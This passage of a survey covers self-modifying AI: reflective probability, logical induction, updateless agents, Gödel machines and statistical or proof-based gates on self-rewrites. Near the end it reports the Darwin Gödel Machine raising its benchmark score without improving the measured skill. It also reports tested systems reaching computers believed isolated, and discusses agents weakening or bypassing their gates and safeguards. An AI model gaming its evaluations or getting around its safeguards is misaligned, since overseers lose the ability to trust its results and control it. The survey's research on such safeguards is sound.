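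The finished paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), uses probability instead. A language can't contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol for the probabilities that an agent assigns to the language's own sentences. Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent actually assigns to φ, and let P('φ') be the language's term for that number. The *reflection principle* is that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

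if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

For example, an agent that gives φ a probability of 0.7 is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

To see why the inequalities have to be strict, take a sentence G that is equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3". Suppose the agent knew its own probabilities exactly:

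- If P(G) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of this and so certain that G is true. P(G) would then be 1.
- If P(G) were 0.3 or more, the agent would be certain that G is false. P(G) would then be 0.

Both cases are contradictory. If we replaced < with ≤ in the principle, we could set both a and b to 0.3, and the agent would again need to know the exact value. With strict inequalities, P(G) can be 0.3. The agent is certain that P('G') is within any positive margin of 0.3, but gives a 30 per cent chance that it is very slightly below 0.3. G is true exactly when P('G') is below 0.3, so its probability is 0.3, as required.

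"Very slightly" here means by less than any ordinary fraction. Like Fallenstein's κ and Weaver's constants, this solution therefore relies on nonstandard numbers.

The proof that such probabilities exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For any assignment of probabilities, we can list every true statement that one of its probabilities lies between two given fractions, then collect all the assignments that give probability 1 to every statement on the list. An assignment that belongs to its own collection satisfies the reflection principle. The theorem guarantees that at least one such assignment exists, but doesn't provide a way to calculate it.

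No program can calculate these probabilities, even roughly, because they must be 1 for everything that arithmetic proves and 0 for everything it refutes. Suppose a program could estimate them to within ¼. We could then write a program A that estimates the probability of "A outputs 1", and outputs 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 otherwise. If A outputs 1, arithmetic can prove this by following A's steps, so the probability is 1, the estimate is at least ¾, and A should have output 0. If A outputs 0, arithmetic can refute "A outputs 1" in the same way, so the estimate is at most ¼ and A should have output 1. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that if the probabilities must also match the truth about the ordinary whole numbers, no formula of arithmetic can even define them, because it would also define truth.

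An agent that uses this logic also can't endorse the reflection principle in general. It gives each instance of the principle probability 1, but according to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, it can't give positive probability to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and the principle always holds. Similarly, Peano arithmetic can prove each instance of Goodstein's theorem but not the theorem itself. The agent's limitation came out of work on the procrastination paradox, which also affects agents that use this logic.

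### A reasoner that defers to its later self

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that a computer can run, given enough time. The algorithm assigns probabilities to the statements of arithmetic, including statements about its own probabilities, and refines them from day to day as it calculates more. These probabilities may contradict one another on any given day, and they become coherent only in the limit.

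Garrabrant and colleagues judge a reasoner by imagining a market in which each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true. Traders can buy or sell the share at a price equal to the reasoner's probability for the statement. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

A logical inductor trusts its later self in roughly the following sense. Suppose it considers whether a certain digit of pi, too distant for it to calculate yet, is a 7. It has no better information than that there are ten possible digits, so it assigns 10 per cent. If it now learns that its later self will assign more than 90 per cent, it should raise its own probability to at least about 90 per cent. For a general statement φ and threshold p, the property is approximately

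P(φ, and my later probability for φ exceeds p) ≥ p × P(my later probability for φ exceeds p).

If the reasoner assigns a 10 per cent chance that its later probability of the digit being a 7 will exceed 0.9, it must assign at least about 9 per cent to both that this will happen and that the digit is a 7. The exact theorem tests gradually whether the probability exceeds p, because a sharp test would allow sentences like G.

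The property holds because a trader could exploit a reasoner without it. Suppose that on learning its later probability will exceed 90 per cent, the reasoner would raise its current one only to 50 per cent. A trader could then buy a bet on the digit for 50 cents, with a refund if the later price is 90 cents or less. Whenever the later price is higher, the trader sells and makes more than 40 cents. If the reasoner repeated this mistake for one distant digit after another, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making it.

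However, the theorem guarantees the property only in the limit, not by any particular date, and Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent deciding about a rewrite on day 1,000 couldn't infer from the theorem that its self-trust on that day was reasonable.

The theorem also covers only the same algorithm with more time to think. Sometimes people shouldn't defer to their later beliefs. Someone may expect that at midnight she will be drunk and 95 per cent sure she can drive home safely, but that gives her no reason to be 95 per cent sure of it now. A faulty rewrite could distort an agent's beliefs in the same way. An agent considering a successor also has to judge what the successor will do, not just what it will believe.

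### Agents that choose their whole policy at once

Demski has lost interest in proof-based tiling, partly because probabilistic results seem strong enough and use methods that look less suspicious. In their 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues ask when an expected-utility maximiser would have a reason to change how it will act later. They say an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity.

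A *self-modifying action* is one that forces the agent's policy to give particular responses to particular observations. Each has a counterpart that looks identical from outside but doesn't change the policy. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to. To find a policy's *effective policy*, we replace each self-modifying action with its pretended counterpart and write the forced responses directly into the policy, repeating until no self-modifying actions are left.

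Suppose our payment planner would ignore Friday's bill, but rewrites itself on Monday to pay it. Its effective policy is to pretend to rewrite itself on Monday and then pay the bill on Friday. An observer would see the same behaviour from both policies. Demski and colleagues assume that rewrites never fail and that every policy has exactly one effective policy, which rules out endless loops of rewrites.

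Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, a proposal by Wei Dai. Such an agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay gains ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average. An ordinary agent that sees heads has nothing left to gain by paying, so it refuses. If it had known about the game beforehand, it would have wanted to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent already pays, so it has one less reason to modify itself.

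One version of the theory, called UDT 1.1, compares the expected utility of every possible policy and adopts the best. For this version, the theorem needs only *policy fairness*, which requires that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The world may reward or punish what the agent does, but not the fact that it rewrote itself. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy π that includes self-modifying actions.
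2. Its effective policy has no self-modifying actions left to replace, so it is its own effective policy.
3. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy, and by policy fairness they are equally good.
4. For every policy that modifies itself, there is thus an equally good one that doesn't, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent makes a single decision that settles everything it will do, so no earlier self has to trust a later one whose choices it can't foresee. A real agent couldn't plan its response to every possible observation in one enormous calculation. Vinge's principle implies that a useful theorem has to allow for an agent that will work out some of its actions later.

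### Agents that choose one action at a time

UDT 1.0, Dai's earlier version, chooses only a response to the observation the agent has just made, and is uncertain about how the agent would respond to other observations. This is more realistic, but it can give the agent a good reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that twice chooses between a red and a green button. Someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second, but it knows whether it is making the first or second choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

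If the agent thinks it will press red at the other choice with probability q, whatever it does now, then it expects 5q dollars from pressing red and 10(1 − q) from pressing green, so it presses red if q is above two thirds. Both selves may reason like this and end up with $5. If the first self could press green and also force the second to press green, it would get $10, so it would prefer that rewrite.

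To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues first assume *policy coordination*. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its actions, judged separately, must look at least as good as the agent's own action. The button example violates this because pressing green twice is the best policy, but pressing green once looks worse than pressing red. To complete the proof, suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Policy fairness implies that its effective policy is just as good overall as its actual one. Policy coordination then implies that the effective policy's action looks at least as good as the self-modifying action, which contradicts the agent's strict preference.

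Demski and colleagues criticise this result too. The agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it considers its own decisions good, so the theorem doesn't explain where the trust comes from.

Their third theorem tries to base the trust on the agent's knowledge of how it makes decisions. It allows only rewrites that change a single response and don't force any further rewrite. The proof compares a rewrite on Monday, which fixes the planner's response on Friday, with the best ordinary action on Monday:

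1. By *fine-grained fairness*, the rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it, given that the planner will give the new response on Friday anyway.
2. This can't be worth more than the best possible combination of an ordinary action on Monday and a response on Friday.
3. By *faith in joint argmax*, that combination is worth no more than the best ordinary action on Monday, given only that Friday's response will be the one from the best combination, whichever that is. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest score.)
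4. By *action coordination*, the planner is certain that this response is also the one that will look best on Friday when judged separately.
5. By *knowledge of decision procedure*, the planner is certain that on Friday it will choose whatever looks best. The condition about Friday therefore adds nothing and we can drop it.

The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action on Monday. The planner never has to know what it will do on Friday.

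Step 3 is the weak point. Suppose the planner can name three possible responses for Friday and values them at 6, 7 and 9. Faith in joint argmax requires it to value "whichever response my calculation ranks highest" at 9 or more before doing the calculation. A planner that valued that unknown response at 8 might prefer to force the response worth 9 now. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and say it almost violates the Vingean requirement.

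The assumptions differ in how much of the trust they explain:

| Assumption | What it requires | Does it explain self-trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy fairness | Only the effective policy affects expected utility | No, it only stops the world from rewarding rewrites as such |
| Policy coordination | A policy that is as good overall also looks as good one action at a time | No, it presupposes that the agent's own decisions are good |
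| Limited self-modification | A rewrite changes one response and forces no further rewrites | No, it only restricts the available rewrites |
| Fine-grained fairness | A rewrite is worth the same as pretending and then giving the new response | No, for the same reason as policy fairness |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule | Yes, in part |
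| Action coordination | The agent is certain that its separate choices will fit together | Mostly presupposes it |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent values its unknown best choice at least as highly as the best one it can name | Mostly presupposes it |

An agent can satisfy faith in joint argmax by overrating its later choices. If the planner valued Friday's unknown response at 20, the proof would still hold, and the planner would decline to rewrite itself out of overconfidence. The theorem therefore describes when an agent will trust itself, not when it should. It also doesn't rule out a rewrite that removes a safeguard but leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged, because the agent has no reason either to make that rewrite or to avoid it.

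The third theorem also relies on expected values inside other expected values, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues say they could handle this with the logic of Christiano and his co-authors, but no computer could run such an agent. Logical induction is computable but fits badly with updateless decision theory, which has the agent act on its initial probabilities. A logical inductor's initial probabilities are close to arbitrary because it has not yet done enough computation to refine them. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on a logical inductor would lead to a more realistic theorem, but they haven't proved one.

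### Allowing the agent to make mistakes

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about Friday's choice. It is an undated article on the website of Ed, a mathematics doctoral student who gives no surname. It cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it is more recent than the paper it builds on. Nothing on the site indicates that anyone has reviewed its proofs.

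By its first theorem, if the agent undervalues its unknown later choice by at most ε, no rewrite looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. In the example above, the planner values the unknown response at 8 when it should be 9, so a rewrite can look better by at most 1. The error doesn't grow because the proof uses faith in joint argmax only once and its other steps are exact.

The article then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the rewards. It argues that the agent's errors vanish on average, including errors about whether its choices will fit together and whether it will follow its rule. However, serious errors can still continue forever if they become rare enough. For example, an agent that makes a serious error in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on will have made 1,000 errors in the first million rounds, or one in a thousand, and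 the average will keep falling towards zero. That would be acceptable if the agent could recover from each error, but a single irreversible rewrite could make it lose its goal.

For the agent to reach the best outcome, the result needs one of two further conditions. Either the agent's action in one situation is independent of what it does in another, or the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. Under the second condition, the agent never has to try an irreversible rewrite, since it can pretend to make the rewrite and then give the response the rewrite would produce. But some ordinary actions are irreversible too, and our payment planner would have to try emptying the account. The argument in the earlier *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* also fails if the agent sometimes explores, because it then doesn't always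 take the action it considers best.

Demski has been working on a different improvement, which lets the separate decisions of an updateless agent communicate. He credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (abramdemski, 2025). In the button example, a message from the first self to the second might let both settle on green. Demski reports that his first proof sketch was incorrect and that he started over several times.

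### Keeping the top level fixed

In an online discussion of Demski's research plans, a critic asked whether it would be easier to give up on agents that can rewrite every part of themselves. Designers could keep a top level fixed, such as the system's learning algorithm, and let the rest become very capable. The critic expected this to make it easier to prove, or at least argue convincingly, that the system will have good properties. Current machine learning already works this way, and so does our payment system if nobody can replace the guard.

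Demski replied that if we don't know what algorithm the system has learned, we can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He also thought it wouldn't help much to prove what the system will be like once it has finished learning, because an interesting system would take too long to finish. The critic answered that a good enough guarantee for the whole system would imply that no part of it could start rewriting the rest, but doubted that people would learn how to give such guarantees for learned systems within two decades.

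A fixed top level removes the need for an endless chain of trust only if the system can't get around it, and Omohundro and Goertzel both expect a capable system to try. This is why Demski and colleagues think tiling is worth studying even for systems that supposedly can't modify themselves. If such a system turns out to be able to modify itself, its designers will want it to have no reason to remove its safeguards.

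## Rewriting only with a certificate: proofs, statistics and tests

A gate lets a system rewrite itself only when there is evidence for the change, called a *certificate*. The certificate can be a proof that the change is good, a statistical test with a known chance of error, or a better score on a benchmark. Proofs give the most assurance but are the hardest to get, and most self-improving systems that people have built rely on benchmarks.

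### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine divides its time between two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for a rewrite it can prove worthwhile. A rewrite can change either program, so the machine can replace its own proof searcher.

The searcher starts with axioms of arithmetic, logic and probability, and adds five kinds of its own:

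- *Hardware:* how each step changes the machine's memory.
- *Reward:* what each input is worth and what each computation costs. In one example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- *Environment:* what the machine may assume about its surroundings. This can be as little as "they follow some computable probability distribution".
- *Initial state:* what the memory contains at the start, including the text of both programs.
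- *Utility:* the goal, such as the highest expected total reward.

The searcher writes a candidate program and tries to prove a *target theorem* about it:

u(switch to the candidate at time t) > u(don't switch at time t).

The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what part of the memory contains, so a bad search can waste time but can't produce an invalid proof. Once the searcher has proved the target theorem, the machine checks that time t hasn't passed and then hands control to the candidate.

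If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find something better later, so the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of every later rewrite. Suppose a candidate would raise the machine's expected reward from 100 to 110 but delete the searcher. If the searcher would otherwise find a rewrite worth 130, the target theorem is false and the machine should wait. Schmidhuber calls a switch "globally optimal" if it is worth more than waiting for any alternative the searcher would produce, even if a much better program exists that the searcher would never have found.

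Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true. If the environment axioms are wrong, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement and then carry it out.

To prove the target theorem, the machine has to compare the candidate rewrite with discoveries it hasn't made yet. It can sometimes do this without calculating either value. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast, which is worth the brief time it takes whatever the machine finds later. In another example, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent can prove that it should set off now and plan the details of its route later.

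Schmidhuber also argues that one proof covers all later rewrites, because the utility function already counts everything in the rest of the machine's life. A proof would therefore have to take later rewrites into account, but that doesn't make the proof possible. If the candidate will also rewrite itself whenever it finds a proof, the machine has to show that the candidate's proofs can be trusted, and it runs into the Löbian obstacle.

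### Why nobody has run a full Gödel machine

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a Gödel machine was not feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived, and later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proof with tests.

One reason is the time it takes to find a proof. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of length l gets a share of about 1 in K^l. With 64 instructions, a proof-writing program of length 20 would get about one step in 10^36. Schmidhuber proves that his search has the "optimal order of complexity", which means this factor doesn't grow as problems get harder. But a search that is 10^36 times too slow won't find anything useful. He expects the machine to rewrite its searcher to make it faster, but the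 machine would first need to use the slow searcher to find a proof for that rewrite.

A faster search wouldn't help if the axioms didn't settle the question. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that might benefit from a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool designed for one agent may confuse another. Nobody knows any axioms that would let us derive the answer. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, also think this is the main difficulty. A Gödel machine can reason about chance, but it needs a mathematical model of the learning system it is meant to change.

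### Code that comes with a proof

It is often much easier to prove that a program never does certain things than to prove that it is the best choice for the future. George Necula used this in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), which describes how a computer can safely run a program from a stranger:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that programs may only read certain parts of the memory.
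2. When a program arrives, the computer goes through its instructions and works out a formula that guarantees, if true, that the program obeys the policy.
3. The program's author supplies a proof of this formula.
4. A small checker verifies the proof, and the computer then runs the program without checking it again.

The author has to do the difficult work of proving the program safe, including finding an invariant for each loop. The computer's owner doesn't need to trust the author or the network. If someone changes the program on the way, the computer works out the formula for the changed program and checks the proof against it, so either the check fails or the changed program is also safe.

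In our payment system, the formula would state the guard's specification, and the planner could prove that a new guard meets it without knowing about future bills. But the proof wouldn't show that the new guard is better than the old one, since a guard that refuses every payment would also meet the specification.

### Changing a language from within

Some programming languages let a running program change the rules of the language. In languages such as Black, a relative of Lisp, an interpreter runs the user's program, a second interpreter runs the first, and so on up a tower. A program can change the interpreter that runs it, which makes it difficult to prove anything about these languages. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) cites Mitchell Wand's result that, in one such setting, if programs have full access to the level above, two programs are interchangeable only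 if they are identical except for their variable names.

Amin proposes allowing these changes if they come with a proof. A *proposer* suggests a change to the system, called the *substrate*, and supplies the evidence that a gate requires. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program, and nobody has to trust it.

In Lisp, (+ 1 2) means "apply + to 1 and 2", and its value is 3. The expression (2 3 4) normally has no value, because 2 isn't a function. In Amin's main example, the proposer suggests letting a number in first position multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. The gate requires a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that the new rules are a *conservative extension* of the old ones, meaning that every expression that had a value before still has the same value. Since (+ 1 2) is still 3, and every other expression that used to work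 also keeps its value, there is a proof and the gate accepts the change.

Another proposal would double every numerical result. It would make (+ 1 2) return 6, so no valid proof exists and the gate rejects the proposal before it can affect the running system.

Each change the gate accepts preserves all the values that existed before it, so the language remains a conservative extension of the original after any number of changes. This is an inductive invariant, and a single fixed checker can verify every step. But the invariant covers only expressions that already had a value. Suppose a payment guard written in this language blocks badly formed requests by stopping with an error. If a later change gives one of these requests a value, the guard may let it through.

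The gate's policy, such as "accept only conservative extensions", can change too. It is stored as data one level up the tower, and a program can alter it only through the gate at that level, which has its own policy. Amin still relies on a proof checker outside the tower, so the system can't rewrite everything. Amin leaves open what one can prove about a system that keeps changing its gates, and whether some substrates and gates can never work together.

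### Sharing out a chance of error

Suppose the planner proposes a new method for recognising fraudulent bills. Nobody can prove that it is more accurate, but we can try both methods on the same sample of bills. The new one might do better only by luck, and as with the million rewrites, this small risk adds up over many tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a useless change, the chance of accepting at least one of 100 such changes is about 99 per cent.

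Wu and colleagues therefore set a limit δ on the chance of *ever* accepting a change that isn't an improvement, and divide it among all the attempts. One possible rule gives attempt number k an error chance of

α(k) = δ / (k(k + 1)).

With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the terms cancel in the sum, and the total never exceeds δ. The chance that at least one test goes wrong is at most the sum of the tests' separate chances, so at most 5 per cent, even over an unlimited number of attempts. This is still true if the planner uses the results of earlier tests to choose its next proposal, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it. Rejected proposals also use up part of the budget.

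One of their tests works like a series of bets. We start with $1 and bet a fixed fraction λ of our money on each bill. We multiply our money by 1 + λ if only the new method classifies the bill correctly, and by 1 − λ if only the old method does. Otherwise it stays the same. The gate accepts the new method if we reach $1/α, which is $40 on the first attempt and $2,200 on the tenth. If the new method is no better, we can't expect to make money, and the chance that we ever reach $1/α is at most α.

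Wu and colleagues also give a formula for a simpler test with a fixed sample. If the true improvement is μ, the following number of comparisons is enough to keep the chance of missing it below β:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

About 236,000 comparisons are enough to give at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of one percentage point on the first attempt, rising to 368,000 on the tenth and 503,000 on the hundredth. An improvement of ten percentage points needs only a hundredth as many. The number of comparisons therefore depends far more on the size of the improvement than on the number of earlier attempts.

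### What the error budget bought in practice

In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, a program calculated 36 integrals numerically and could change how finely it divided each one up. They ran 2,000 series of 40 proposals under each of several rules. These are the results for the looser of two accuracy requirements:

| Rule for accepting a change | Series with at least one bad change | Final success rate | Comparisons per series |
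|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a short test | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Also passes a longer test with a 5% error chance | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Also passes a longer test with a share of a 5% budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Never accept | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Longer tests prevented bad changes but used about nine times the resources. Dividing an error budget among the tests worked no better than allowing a 5 per cent error rate for each one. Under the stricter accuracy requirement, even the short test made no mistakes, so the longer tests used more resources without improving the results.

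On artificial data, the budget reduced the share of series with a bad change from 3–4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. But almost all the mistakes it prevented were changes that had no effect, and it also blocked some useful ones, so the systems ended up slightly worse. For one size of improvement, a test limited to 512 observations had a 29 per cent chance of accepting the change when the allowed error was 5 per cent, but less than a 5 per cent chance at the smaller error allowed for the tenth attempt.

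Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a neural network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. In the first of two attempts, they drew 25,000 test images. The new network alone was right on 3,941 of them and the old one alone on 954, so the gate accepted the new network. In the second attempt, the counts were 401 and 405, and the gate rejected the candidate. On previously unused images, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent, and the rejected one would have added only 0.04 percentage points. This shows that such a gate can run on a real learning system, but two attempts are far too few to measure its error rate. In a 2026 revision of the paper, they stopped counting some earlier results as certified improvements because the published bounds didn't support them.

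A fixed error budget can eventually stop improvement. If the evidence from any one test can favour "better" over "no better" by a factor of at most L, a test with error chance α accepts a real improvement with probability at most Lα. If the error chances of all the tests add up to at most δ, the system accepts at most Lδ changes on average. With L = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that is at most 50 changes on average, however long the system runs. The system can avoid this limit by collecting more evidence as time goes on.

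The system must not be able to rewrite the test, the test data or the record of how much of the budget it has used. Otherwise it might reset the record and start again with a full budget. Because the system can never replace this gate, the problem of trusting a new one does not arise.

### Allowing a share of bad updates

A gate could instead limit the share of accepted updates that are bad, as TRUST does in Gao, Qi and Cui's *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026). TRUST counts an update as bad if it lowers the system's true score by at least ε, and it keeps the expected share of bad updates among those accepted below a limit q.

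This lets the gate become less strict as the system succeeds, since one bad update among five accepted ones adds only a fifth to the share. In the experiments, q was 0.30, which divided equally over 30 rounds gives 0.01 per round. The error chance for a round is this amount multiplied by one more than the number of updates accepted so far, up to a maximum. It rises from 1 per cent at the start to 5 per cent after four acceptances, so the betting target falls from $100 to $20. A language model also rates each proposal, and the more promising ones get more of the budget. Its ratings affect how many good updates are accepted, but the guarantee holds even if they are poor.

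Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that could edit their own prompts, memory and workflow but not the language model inside them. They used two language models and three benchmarks, two of reading comprehension and one of programming. They compared TRUST with a "greedy" gate, which accepted every update that scored higher on the validation tasks. On average, 45.59 per cent of the updates the greedy gate accepted were not real improvements, against 2.78 per cent for TRUST. In one of the six combinations of model and benchmark, the greedy gate's agents at one point fell an average of 8.48 percentage points below their earlier best. The largest average drop for TRUST in any combination was 0.27 points.

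The final scores were much closer. Agents gained 24.8 percentage points on average with TRUST and about 23.6 with the greedy gate, which did better in two of the six combinations. TRUST accepted only 11 to 21 per cent of the real improvements it evaluated. The greedy gate accepted many more, which made up for most of the harm from its mistakes.

Gao and colleagues also tried two versions of the gate from *Statistical Gödel Machines*. One never accepted an update, and the other accepted three across all runs. We should expect this given the sample sizes above, since each validation set had only 200 examples. A limit on the chance of making even one mistake may be too strict for so little data.

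TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With the experiments' settings, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30 per cent of accepted updates will lower the true score by ten percentage points or more. The guarantee also depends on an assumption about reusing validation tasks. An agent that has seen feedback on a task may get better at that task without improving in general. TRUST corrects for this, but Gao and colleagues have no way to determine from the data how large the correction should be.

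A limit on the share of bad updates makes sense if the system can recover from them. It is less suitable for protecting a goal, because if an agent makes 49 good updates and then one that destroys its goal, only 2 per cent of its updates are bad.

### Changes that make learning impossible

A system may lose its ability to learn from data even if every change improves its measured score. Suppose our planner detects fraud from the size of a payment, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and flags the payment if a polynomial of this number is positive. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 payments of different sizes, including random ones. A perfect score on those 20 payments would therefore be no evidence that the planner will classify the next one correctly. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the existing data, so an agent that judges itself by this fit can keep raising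 the degree forever.

The *VC dimension* of a family of classifiers is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d in one variable, it is d + 1. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) treat all the classifiers that an agent could reach by modifying itself as one family. They prove that the agent keeps a guarantee of learning from a limited amount of data, whatever the data look like, if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. The family's VC dimension can be infinite even if each version of the agent has a finite one, because the dimension may grow without limit from version to version.

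They propose a gate with two requirements:

- *Validation:* the new version's error rate on separate validation data must be lower by at least 2ε + τ.
- *Capacity:* the new version must belong to a family, chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.

Here ε is the largest likely gap between the validation error rate and the true error rate of any classifier in the family. The new version might be worse than it looks by ε and the old one better by ε, so an apparent improvement of 2ε + τ means a real one of at least τ. Since each accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least τ, the number of changes is limited. If the true error rate starts at 30 per cent, the lowest in the family is 10 per cent and τ is 1 percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

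The gate can reuse the same validation data any number of times, because ε covers every classifier in the family at once. It therefore doesn't need a budget that shrinks with each attempt. But ε grows with K, so a large family requires much more data.

The theorem requires all the data to come independently from one fixed distribution, and it covers the worst case. Large neural networks that can memorise random labels still often do well on new data, so an agent that exceeds the cap loses this guarantee but may go on learning. Wang and colleagues also note that an agent that can weaken the gate may have a reason to do so. They say the gate must either stay fixed or accept only changes to itself that preserve the cap, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of protecting the gate.

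### Replacing proof with benchmark scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine drops proofs and statistical guarantees. It starts with one agent, a simple program that uses a language model to write software and can run commands and edit files. At each step, the system picks an agent from its archive. This agent reads records of its failures on a benchmark, suggests a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the resulting new agent.

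Zhang and colleagues reason that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, because its own code is a program. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

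The language model inside the agents never changed, so the improvements came from changes to the program around it, such as adding better file-editing tools and making several attempts at a problem before choosing one. These improvements also carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the best one scored 59.5 per cent, so it is unlikely that the best agent had merely adapted to one model's quirks.

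The Polyglot scores show why a selected result needs a separate check. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that the system used during its search, but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick an agent that was partly lucky, and the statistical gates are meant to control this error.

The system's gate also accepts agents that score lower than their parents. It keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, and the score only affects how often the system picks that agent later. The best SWE-bench agent descends from two versions that scored lower than their parents, so a gate that required an improvement each time would have blocked that route. A variant of the system that always continued from its latest agent did worse, because one bad change made all the later ones harder.

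*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. This criterion is closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, which also compares what would follow from each choice, but it uses an estimate instead of a proof.

A benchmark certifies only what it measures, and in a separate experiment the Darwin Gödel Machine once raised its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues rely on other safeguards, including time limits, isolation from the rest of the computer, and people who monitor the changes. The system also can't rewrite the procedure that selects agents and maintains the archive.

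### How much of AI development AI now does

AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of building their successors. In "When AI builds itself", Anthropic (June 2026) reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and Claude models made the ratings behind the second.

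Claude does this work under human supervision, so its certificate is mostly the judgement of the people who approve the work, supported by tests. As far as is publicly known, no developer of large language models requires a proof that a new model is better than the last, or keeps an error budget for the whole series of models. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reviewed research on self-improving systems and found the same pattern, with statistical estimates and benchmark scores replacing the Gödel machine's proofs. Human reviewers can consider things that no benchmark measures, but nobody knows their error rate, and they have less time for each change as AI systems produce more changes.

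## What a proof about code leaves open about the world

Suppose the gate for our payment system did require a proof for every change, and every proof was correct. Each proof would still be about a *formal model*, a mathematical description of the program, the computer that runs it and anything else the proof covers. If this description is wrong or leaves out something important, the system can do harm even though the proof is valid.

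### How a verified system can still do harm

The specification may not express what its author wanted. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a manifesto for AI that provably meets human requirements, mentions that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A lock with that code can satisfy the specification "do nothing until someone enters the right code". But preventing unauthorised launches, which is what its owners wanted, also depends on how easy the code is to guess.

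The model of the system's surroundings may be wrong. In July 2026, AI companies disclosed evaluations in which systems that the evaluators believed were isolated could reach outside computers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its controls after one such case. A safety proof that assumed this isolation could have been valid without establishing what the system would reach.

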